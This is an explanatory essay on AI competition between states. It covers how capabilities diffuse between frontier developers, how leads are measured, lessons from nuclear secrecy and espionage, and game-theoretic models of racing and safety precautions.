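# AI competition between states: secrecy, shared models and the spread of capabilities

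## What passes between rival AI developers and how a lead is measured

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. The leading ones are in the United States (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) and China (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai). Governments care who is ahead because many expect access to strong AI to become a source of national power. Although they compete, these companies train their models on much of the same public text and read the same research papers. They can download some of each other's models for free, and a company that buys access to a rival's model can train its own on the answers.

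The spread of a capability or of knowledge from the developer that first had it to others, with or without its consent, is usually called diffusion. It raises the questions of whether companies and states can really compete while using the same data and models, and what secrecy is worth if capabilities spread anyway. The answers depend largely on what spreads, because the things that go into a model spread in very different ways.

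### The parts of a model and how they travel

A model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, the model attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a program adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. Training requires data, compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and know-how, meaning the methods, code and unwritten experience needed to make use of the data and compute. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model without asking anyone.

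Apart from the trade in chips, the main channels between developers are these:

- publication, when a developer puts out papers, code or datasets itself;
- staff moves, when researchers or interns change employer and take their experience along;
- theft and accidental leaks;
- open release, when a developer lets anyone download the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model;
- use of outputs, when a rival puts questions to the model and trains on the answers, a practice called distillation.

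Two developers sometimes arrive at the same idea independently. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier carried out in 2022, counts this as diffusion too, though Cottier found little of it. Cottier studied models resembling GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. The cost estimates have wide error ranges and concern models far weaker than today's, so they are more useful for comparing relative costs than as dollar figures.

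For developers trying to replicate GPT-3, data was easier to obtain than compute. Rethink Priorities estimated that producing GPT-3's raw training text cost about $660,000, and that the compute for a typical project of that kind cost about thirty times as much. Developers who had the raw text still had to process it. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that tried to replicate GPT-3, lost about four weeks because it lacked large ready-made datasets and the code to prepare them.

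*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from the Soviet spies in the American bomb programme, sorts know-how by how easily a spy could carry it. A simple abstract idea fits in a message. Engineering detail can be written down, but it takes thousands of pages. The rest is a tacit sense of which data to select and which line of research will pay off, which researchers call taste. Students pick it up over years of seeing how an adviser reacts to the problems they propose. The obvious way for a rival to get it is to hire someone who has it.

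Even written knowledge, such as training code, helps some followers much more than others. Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more money and talent, by about two weeks. Knowing all of GPT-3's training settings would have saved a replicator around 8 per cent of the compute. Neither figure suggests that a strong laboratory gains much time from reading a rival's code, at least when much of the method is already public, as it was then.

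Compute cannot be copied, so a follower has to buy chips, rent them or find a sponsor. In the GPT-3 cases, the shortage of compute was the biggest obstacle for followers, and the shortage of skilled people was the second biggest. Each company also has to divide its chips among serving customers, training stronger models and running safety research (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

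The first of the two questions turns largely on compute, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple way to see why. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *H*(*i*), and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Both *H* and *A* improve from year to year, so a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), including for the richest developer. The same published improvement therefore helps followers reach the old frontier and the leader move past it. Rivals can share nearly every idea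 and still compete, because money and chips determine who reaches the next capability first.

The result holds only if the improvements reach everyone equally and performance has no ceiling. Once a task is nearly solved, as reading handwritten digits has been since the early 2000s, the leader has little room to improve and the others catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that compute alone does not guarantee a strong model, since training at scale is a hard engineering problem.

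A follower that obtains a model's weights has the finished model and can skip most of the work of developing it. A developer that releases weights cannot take them back. The follower still needs compute to run the model for many users, but Rethink Priorities estimated that even the largest practical deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost only about a fifth as much as developing one. The weights give the follower the leader's current capabilities and a better starting point for further training, but not the experience of building the model or the leader's ability to produce its successor. A model's outputs reveal less than its weights because they show only how it behaves on the questions the rival asks.

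### Knowing that and knowing how

A developer can hide the fact that it has achieved something, and it can separately hide how it did so. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) similarly distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about science and code.

In March 2026, details of an unannounced Anthropic model became public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store. The draft named the model, Claude Mythos, and called it "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Rivals could learn that training was complete, that the model was larger than Anthropic's earlier ones and expensive to run, and that it did dramatically better at coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The reporting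 contained nothing about how Anthropic had trained it.

Five days later, a different sort of know-how did leak when Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained around 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The code showed how the software around the model directs it and lets it use other programs, which a competitor could imitate. The leak did not include the model's weights.

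The GPT-3 cases suggest that the news of a success can be worth guarding, as well as the method. DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and chips. In Cottier's reading, they lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making it bigger would bring predictable gains. DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI's publication, while Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, took 23 months to match it. News of a success seems to matter most to a rival that could already have done the work but had not thought it worth the money. However, OpenAI's paper also disclosed much of the method, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the news from that of the technical details.

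Secrecy mainly gives a developer more time in the lead, but it accounts for only part of that lead. Bostrom observes that copying takes time and effort, so the originator of an idea has a head start even if it publishes everything. Rethink Priorities guessed that if the papers behind GPT-3 had never appeared, another developer would have needed about six months to find either the same capabilities or the underlying scaling laws, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months.

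A rival can also learn a secret technique by discovering it independently. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics that anyone clever enough can find. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but it appeared in the open literature years later. A capable AI system could shorten that delay for many technological secrets at once, including those of its own makers.

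### Gap, lag and catch-up time

How far ahead is the leader? There are at least three ways to answer, and people often mix them up.

The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on some scale at a given moment. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. On a chart of capability against time, like those in *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, the gap is the vertical distance between the two curves and the lag is the horizontal distance. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have averaged eight points and four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. A third measure, catch-up time, is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving.

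An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. The leader scores 100 on an index after gaining two points a month for the past year. Two followers each score 80, which gives them a gap of 20 points and a lag of ten months. Both followers are also gaining two points a month when the leader stops improving.

The first follower lives off its own research and its own chips, so it arrives at 100 in ten months. The second owes a point and a half of its monthly gain to the leader's newest papers and outputs, and only half a point to its own work. If it has already absorbed everything the leader has let out, it carries on at half a point a month and needs 40 months. Should either of them steal the leader's weights, its catch-up time shrinks to however long it takes to set up the machines. Nobody looking at the gap, the lag or even the followers' recent speed could have told these cases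 apart. (Some of the formal models of 2026 turn on the same distinction, between what a follower discovers and what it copies.)

The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on tests with private questions and by four to six months on tests with public ones. The lag also depends on which dates are compared. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and selected outside users got it on 7 April, so an outsider who counts from the release may miss six weeks of the leader's progress.

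Catch-up time is even harder to measure because nobody can observe it while the leader keeps advancing, so the closest substitute is a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model of July 2026, about five months behind the American frontier on a backward-looking measure, but projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview eight to nine months after that model's release. The projection extends a trend that Moonshot set while American laboratories were still publishing and selling access, so it does not show how fast Moonshot would progress if they stopped.

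For a leader considering slowing down, the measure that matters is catch-up time, because it determines how long the leader could pause before a rival caught up.

### Two intuitions about sharing

The usual reason for a leader to slow down is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer's progress creates and everyone bears. Reasonable people start with opposite intuitions about whether sharing technology raises or lowers this risk.

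One hunch is that sharing removes the reward for being first. Gan, an economist, considers the extreme case in which every laboratory publishes each capability finding immediately. No laboratory can then gain a lead by hurrying. And because one laboratory's discovery advances all of them, a laboratory that considers speeding up has to weigh all of the added danger, not just its own part. Bostrom argues more loosely that the surer developers are of sharing in the benefits even if they lose the race, the less reason they have to put speed above safety. These proposals are separate, since a leader could promise its rivals a share of the profits without showing them any code, or publish the code and keep the profits from running it.

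The other hunch is that sharing removes the lead that a developer could use to work on safety. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that making a very advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work after the system is finished. A developer a year ahead has time to do that work, but one only a few weeks ahead would lose first place by doing it, perhaps to somebody less careful. The more rivals there are close behind, the more likely it is that one of them will not wait.

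Bostrom could hold both views at once because they describe different amounts of sharing. No developer can gain a lead if everything passes between them instantly, but if nothing does, the leader may have room to be careful, if it chooses to. Real sharing falls in between. Gan concedes that releases come late, that laboratories hold some research back, and that foreign rivals read what they do publish. Even if laboratories held nothing back, unequal compute would leave them something to race for. Partial sharing could therefore bring the followers close to the leader while still giving them a reason to race, which is worse than either extreme.

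A leading developer can use its lead only if it knows it has one, which is an argument for disclosing achievements while keeping techniques secret. But a follower that learns it is only a few weeks behind may decide to speed up.

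## Nuclear secrecy, espionage and shared technology, 1940–1970

Advocates and critics of AI secrecy both cite the atomic bomb. The United States built it in heavy secrecy, yet the Soviet Union tested a copy four years after the first American test. But a country needed more than the design to build a bomb, and most of the states able to build one have never done so.

Physicists in several countries were studying chain reactions before governments imposed secrecy. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at the University of Birmingham, published a paper on calculating critical mass, the amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. Peierls and Otto Frisch then showed the British government that a bomb would take kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. Peierls's paper also helped two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, arrive at an estimate of 10 kilograms before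 the German invasion stopped their work in 1941. The historian David Holloway, who tells this story in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), thinks the Soviet Union had the people to build a bomb without spies, though more slowly.

### What the Manhattan Project hid and what it published

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project, treated all its information as secret from the start. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the work of the historian Alex Wellerstein, according to whom security officers wanted to keep out enemy and allied spies and to prevent the project's own scientists, American politicians and the public from seeing the whole of it. They succeeded except against the Soviet Union, then an ally. Groves worried a lot about Congress, which could have cut off the money.

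Security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail, but they caught no spy at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging of the spies, arrived with the British team. British officials vouched for him and the Americans made no further inquiry, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

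On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves supported the Smyth Report partly for security reasons. Tens of thousands of people were about to leave the project, and an official account would show them the limits of what they could say. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Wellerstein's remark that "disclosure could be a form of control as well".

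According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Smyth could include a fact only if it met three conditions. It had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. Competent scientists had to know it already or be able to deduce it. And it had to either have no real bearing on making bombs or be something that 15 scientists in a good college laboratory could discover within a year.

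The censors left the basic nuclear physics in the Smyth Report. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how they removed the work on bomb design, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The published version has only two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State that used a fifth of the Manhattan Project's resources.

Soviet engineers still found the report useful. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who describes it as their general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems and a primer for thousands of new workers. Groves had guarded the most advanced technical details, but his critics thought the general outline of the programme would save a rival more time. Gordin judges that, in the late 1940s, the critics were more right than wrong.

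Groves then asked a committee of seven project scientists, led by his adviser Richard Tolman, what other information to release. They replied in November 1945 that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would disastrously weaken the country in perhaps twenty years.

### What the spies took and how much time it saved

The first Soviet bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium. This is a harder design than the simplest atomic bomb, which fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. Two spies had separately supplied the implosion design, which helped persuade Soviet leaders that it was not an American trick. Fuchs also warned that plutonium fissions spontaneously, which Soviet scientists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges.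 In all, the spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

The Soviet government did not always use the intelligence it obtained. In October 1941 an agent in London sent Moscow the British report concluding that a bomb was feasible with 25 pounds of enriched uranium, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation.

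The Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American one. Estimates of how much later it would have come without espionage range from no time at all to about three years:

- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.
- Holloway, in his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, wrote that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, a saving of two to three years.
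- FAS cites estimates of about two years.
- Gordin thinks it an open question whether the Soviets saved any time, though he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

The estimates differ partly because they were based on different information. The committee judged what each known spy could have betrayed. To support its figure, it estimated that the American project would have been at least 18 months further on if it had started with the same information. The committee knew little about the Soviet laboratories, and its list of spies omitted Ted Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, and Oscar Seborer. Historians identified Seborer only in 2019, as The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported. Holloway, by contrast, could interview the Soviet physicists and judge how far they might have got on their own.

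Wellerstein and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also disagree about how much work it took to check the stolen information. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell most of his staff where his information came from, and they repeated much of the American work. Wellerstein therefore thinks it is hard to quantify how much work espionage saved. The paper replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, which seems right.

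The time that espionage saved the Soviets is also hard to estimate because information speeds up a project only when it helps with the step holding it up. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but his plutonium reactor had to shut down for a year. The Americans had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before they learned which process was best. Fuchs gave the Soviets the theory behind that process, but they still produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. A saving of around two years is plausible, but this estimate rests more on informed judgement than on calculation.

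Even a small gain in time may have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed his new bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

### What an explosion tells a rival

Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information and the bombing of Nagasaki as the second, because Nagasaki revealed that plutonium worked. After the war, scientists who opposed tighter secrecy argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb was possible, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. In a reply to a reader of *Why spy?*, Wellerstein says the argument is correct if the purpose of secrecy is a permanent monopoly. Generals such as Groves had the more modest aim of making a rival's bomb cost more and take longer.

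Stalin's government had known for years that an atomic bomb was probably feasible, and its agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device in July 1945. Yet in May of that year Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. The bombing removed any doubt that such a weapon would work, and showed him what it did to a city and that the Americans were willing to use it.

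The hydrogen bomb, far more powerful than the atomic bomb, is a clearer test of whether an announcement alone can spur a rival. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended developing one, but Beria did nothing. At the end of January 1950 President Truman announced the American programme without giving technical details. Beria immediately ordered draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within a month.

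The American test of November 1952, which had a yield of ten megatons, made less impression on Soviet leaders. According to Holloway's Nuclear Museum interview, they did not know how large the explosion had been and were not sure it was thermonuclear. In 1954, Soviet aircraft collected radioactive debris from later tests, which showed what kind of bomb the Americans had. Soviet scientists did not work out its design from the debris, but arrived at an equivalent design themselves and tested it in November 1955.

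### Material that a spy could not carry

Most of the work of making a nuclear bomb is producing the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium to begin. Groves had tried to bring the world's supply of uranium and thorium under Western control, and in December he claimed to hold about 90 per cent of it.

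In May 1945 the Soviet project sent Khariton and another scientist to Germany, where they found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town. Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The main supply came from large deposits found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Groves had delayed the Soviet programme somewhat, but his figure depended on nobody finding more ore. Once the Soviet state made uranium a priority, it found as much as it needed.

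The leaks also made controls on materials less effective. The Soviets' early ore was too poor to enrich cheaply for a uranium bomb, but they could use it to breed plutonium, and spies had told them how to use plutonium. Knowledge alone was not enough to produce a bomb quickly, however. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the design, but Britain started late, needed years to build the plants, and did not test a bomb until October 1952.

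### From international control to Atoms for Peace

Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb wanted to discuss it with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. One of them, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, hoped that openness with Stalin would lead both countries to see the bomb as a common threat. The committee advising Truman eventually recommended telling Stalin that the weapon existed. Truman only hinted at it when they met in July 1945, and the two governments held no substantive talks about it for almost a year. The historian David Holloway was sympathetic to Bohr when he began his research, but came to doubt that Stalin would ever have seen the bomb as a common threat. He still believes that a frank statement might have left less distrust.

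The first detailed proposal was the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials who led the work. The report argued that inspectors alone could not police a world in which each nation ran its own atomic plants and competed with the others. It proposed to remove the competition by giving the "intrinsically dangerous" activities to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, and leaving safer ones to nations.

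The Authority could not work without sharing knowledge, but the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write, admitted that doing so could speed up a rival's bomb. Secrecy also hampered public debate. The plan relied partly on "denaturing", treating fissile material to make it harder to use in a weapon. Because the government could not publish the technical facts, many people overestimated the protection denaturing offered.

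Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. It added penalties that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it blocked the plan. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Accepting would have required Stalin to stop his own programme while the Americans kept their weapons and the experience of building them. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. The exposure that year of Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviets, may have further reduced the chances of an agreement.

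Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which forbade exchanging information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until effective international safeguards existed. By 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect. In his Atoms for Peace speech that December, President Eisenhower offered help with civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. A new Act in 1954 allowed such cooperation, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful uses and check that nuclear material did not go into weapons.

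Soviet scientists also shared some nuclear research, while the weapons programmes carried on as before. Kurchatov pressed for the Soviet Union to present serious papers at the first international conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in 1955. A year later, speaking at a British laboratory, he disclosed Soviet research on controlled fusion of a kind that Western governments still classified.

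### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the dispute over civilian help

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear material, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had already tested weapons promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. IAEA inspectors work largely like auditors, comparing a country's records of its nuclear material with what they find at its plants.

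In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022), who also model such bargains formally, argue that this one has worked remarkably well. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a large increase in nuclear powers within a decade. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager credit civilian assistance with helping to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them.

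Critics reply that the same assistance brings a country closer to a bomb, because a civilian reactor makes plutonium and running one trains engineers. India's nuclear explosion of 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager acknowledge this worry and cite work on it by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann.

The fact that nine states have nuclear weapons does not show whether the treaty limited their spread. Five of the nine had tested weapons before the treaty existed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. The treaty may have restrained its members, but the pattern would look much the same if the states that wanted weapons had simply stayed out. Alliances also reduced demand, since countries under American protection had less need for their own bombs.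 The bargain probably helped where a government was undecided and inspectors could follow the material. It did much less where a government had already decided to build weapons, and the aid could do harm in those cases.

### Locks for a rival's warheads

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, which would have endangered both countries.

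It did not become a general practice. RAND attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between the two sides' experts, and blames the lack of such contact for the failure to do the same with China and Pakistan. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China and the United States cooperated on civilian nuclear science, power and safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. But that cooperation evidently did not extend to warheads.

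American officials also objected to sharing the locks with Pakistan because they feared that a government with better control over its weapons would feel safe keeping them closer to launch, which might raise the overall risk. RAND sees the same danger in AI, because armed forces will use a more controllable system more widely. Much AI safety work also improves capabilities directly. For instance, the tests that measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could help a developer train it to do so. RAND therefore considers it safer to share risk management practices and incident reports than technical methods.

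### Where AI differs

Nuclear and AI espionage differ most in how easily the stolen technology can be copied. A government that stole the design of the bomb still needed years of mining and construction to build one, but a thief can copy a model's weights almost for free and without a comparable delay. Stolen ideas may be worth less than stolen weights. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that ideas would matter greatly if AI progress depended on a few abstract insights comparable to implosion, and much less if it came mainly from building larger models.

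Private companies develop most advanced AI. They have nothing like the government's system of security clearances, and an employee who steals from them risks a lighter sentence than an atomic spy did. The Manhattan Project's spies acted mostly out of political conviction, whereas money is likely to be a stronger motive in a commercial laboratory. A treaty between governments would also have to bind firms that make their money from the technology.

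AI's civilian uses make it harder to inspect than nuclear technology. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs plants that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often the same system, so checking one means looking into a country's economic and military secrets. Stafford and Trager note that a country gains little from almost having a bomb, while each advance in AI brings immediate benefits. A follower that agrees to stop therefore gives up more in AI than in nuclear weapons.

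Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. A spy cannot send them in a message, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on chips and on information could reinforce each other. In the nuclear case, the loss of the plutonium design undermined the control of uranium. But chips have an enormous civilian market, and developers need fewer of them as algorithms improve. A limit on chips would therefore need constant revision, whereas a nuclear inspector can use one threshold for decades because the critical mass of plutonium in a given design stays the same.

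## Early theories of racing, information and openness, 2013–2024

Between 2013 and 2023, researchers at Oxford, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, used game theory to study when a smaller gap between rivals, or better knowledge of its size, makes a race more dangerous. The nuclear cases do not settle this question. The researchers' models leave out most of what happens in a real competition, but they show which assumption each conclusion depends on.

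### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses how much safety, *s*, to keep, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is

*c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins, and only that team builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

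A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, so it has no reason to take risks. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and *µ*, all equally likely. Precautions can change a score by at most one point, so skill usually decides the race when *µ* is large, and recklessness usually does when *µ* is small.

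The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. How much safety they maintain depends on what they know. The case of two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) with capabilities between 0 and 2 illustrates this.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to it, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that gives up a sliver of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/*µ*. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *se*. But with *n* teams in the race, it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

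*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. For the two teams in the example it is exactly 1, so neither cuts corners and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, capable teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. The equilibrium is

*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. For two fully hostile teams, this is half of the team's capability. The more capable team always wins, and the risk of disaster, averaged over all possible pairs, is 33 per cent.

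If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has to be just reckless enough that the follower does not find it worth overtaking. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ. To match the leader's score, the follower would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then all that winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when the leader's safety is

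*s* = Δ/*e*

with the same maximum. The average risk in the example is now 42 per cent.

The extra risk comes from races between closely matched teams. A leader with a capability of 1.8 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the risk is 10 per cent whatever the weaker team's capability. Making both capabilities public reduces the risk when the teams are far apart, because the leader can be completely safe against a rival at 0.4. But against a rival at 1.6 it lowers its safety to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. In this example, three in four pairs of teams are close enough for the leader to cut corners. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak winners, which are less common because a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker.

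The ranking changes with the settings. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Spread of capability (*µ*) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and public information is safer than private when enmity is moderate and skill counts for little. Lower enmity always helps. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it under private information when skill matters a lot, because the best of many teams is likely to be skilled enough not to take risks. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

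These results are about knowing how capable a rival is, not giving it code or ideas. But the formula for public information also shows what happens when a leader shares know-how. If the leader is at 1.8 and the follower at 1.0, and both are fully hostile, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If the leader's papers lift the follower to 1.4, the gap halves and the risk rises to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. In this example, sharing would have to halve enmity to bring the risk back to 20 per cent.

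### When the stronger side can lose

In the 2013 model, the tiniest advantage in score wins the race for certain. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called this assumption extreme, along with the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the finished version of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the same payoffs and the same three states of knowledge for a race between two states, but made the outcome partly a matter of luck. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

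exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 73 per cent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent and the model approaches the 2013 model.

The difference is clearest when two fully hostile states are equally capable and know it. In the 2013 model, each keeps cutting safety to get ahead of the other until neither has any left. When luck plays a part, a state at safety level *s* that reduces it by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by only *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *s* to the state, so this raises its expected payoff by *sm*ε/4, while the added risk lowers it by ε/2. The two effects balance at *s* = 2/*m*. At a decisiveness *m* of 10, the states keep a safety level of 0.2, at 5 they keep 0.4, and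 at 2 or below they take no risks.

This is why either public or private information can be the riskier of the two. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information riskier when *m* was above about 6, and private information riskier below that. As *m* falls and luck matters more, rivals that know they are evenly matched quickly restore their safety. A state that knows only its own capability cannot tell whether its rival is close, so it adjusts much more slowly. The threshold of 6 applies only to those settings. With the same enmity and *µ*, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent under both kinds of information, so slightly different settings could move the threshold a long way.

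The two models agree on much else. Learning only one's own capability never reduces the risk, and more enmity never makes a race safer. Very decisive races between hostile states can still be more dangerous when capabilities are public. The models disagree about public information because of one assumption, that the higher score always wins. The basic version of the 2023 model still reverses the ranking even though it keeps the other assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster.

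Dropping that second assumption makes all three cases more dangerous. If the overall risk also depends on the loser's precautions, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. The loser also tends to be the weaker and more reckless side. When no state knows any side's capabilities, fully hostile states that contribute equally to the risk may keep only half the safety they otherwise would. Including the loser's precautions seems more realistic for AI, since a developer that comes second may still have a very powerful system.

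Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government saw that the race was close and revived a satellite programme it had allowed to slip. It launched its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. In the same years, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production to discourage the Americans, but the US Air Force, which privately believed it was far behind, pushed ahead with its own missiles. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

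The missile case fits the model only loosely. In the model, a state without information about its rival still knows how capable a rival is likely to be, whereas the Air Force was wrong about this. The case is better evidence that bluffing is dangerous than that private information is. Each combination of a large or small gap with private or public information also has only one case, which is enough to illustrate a theory but not to test it.

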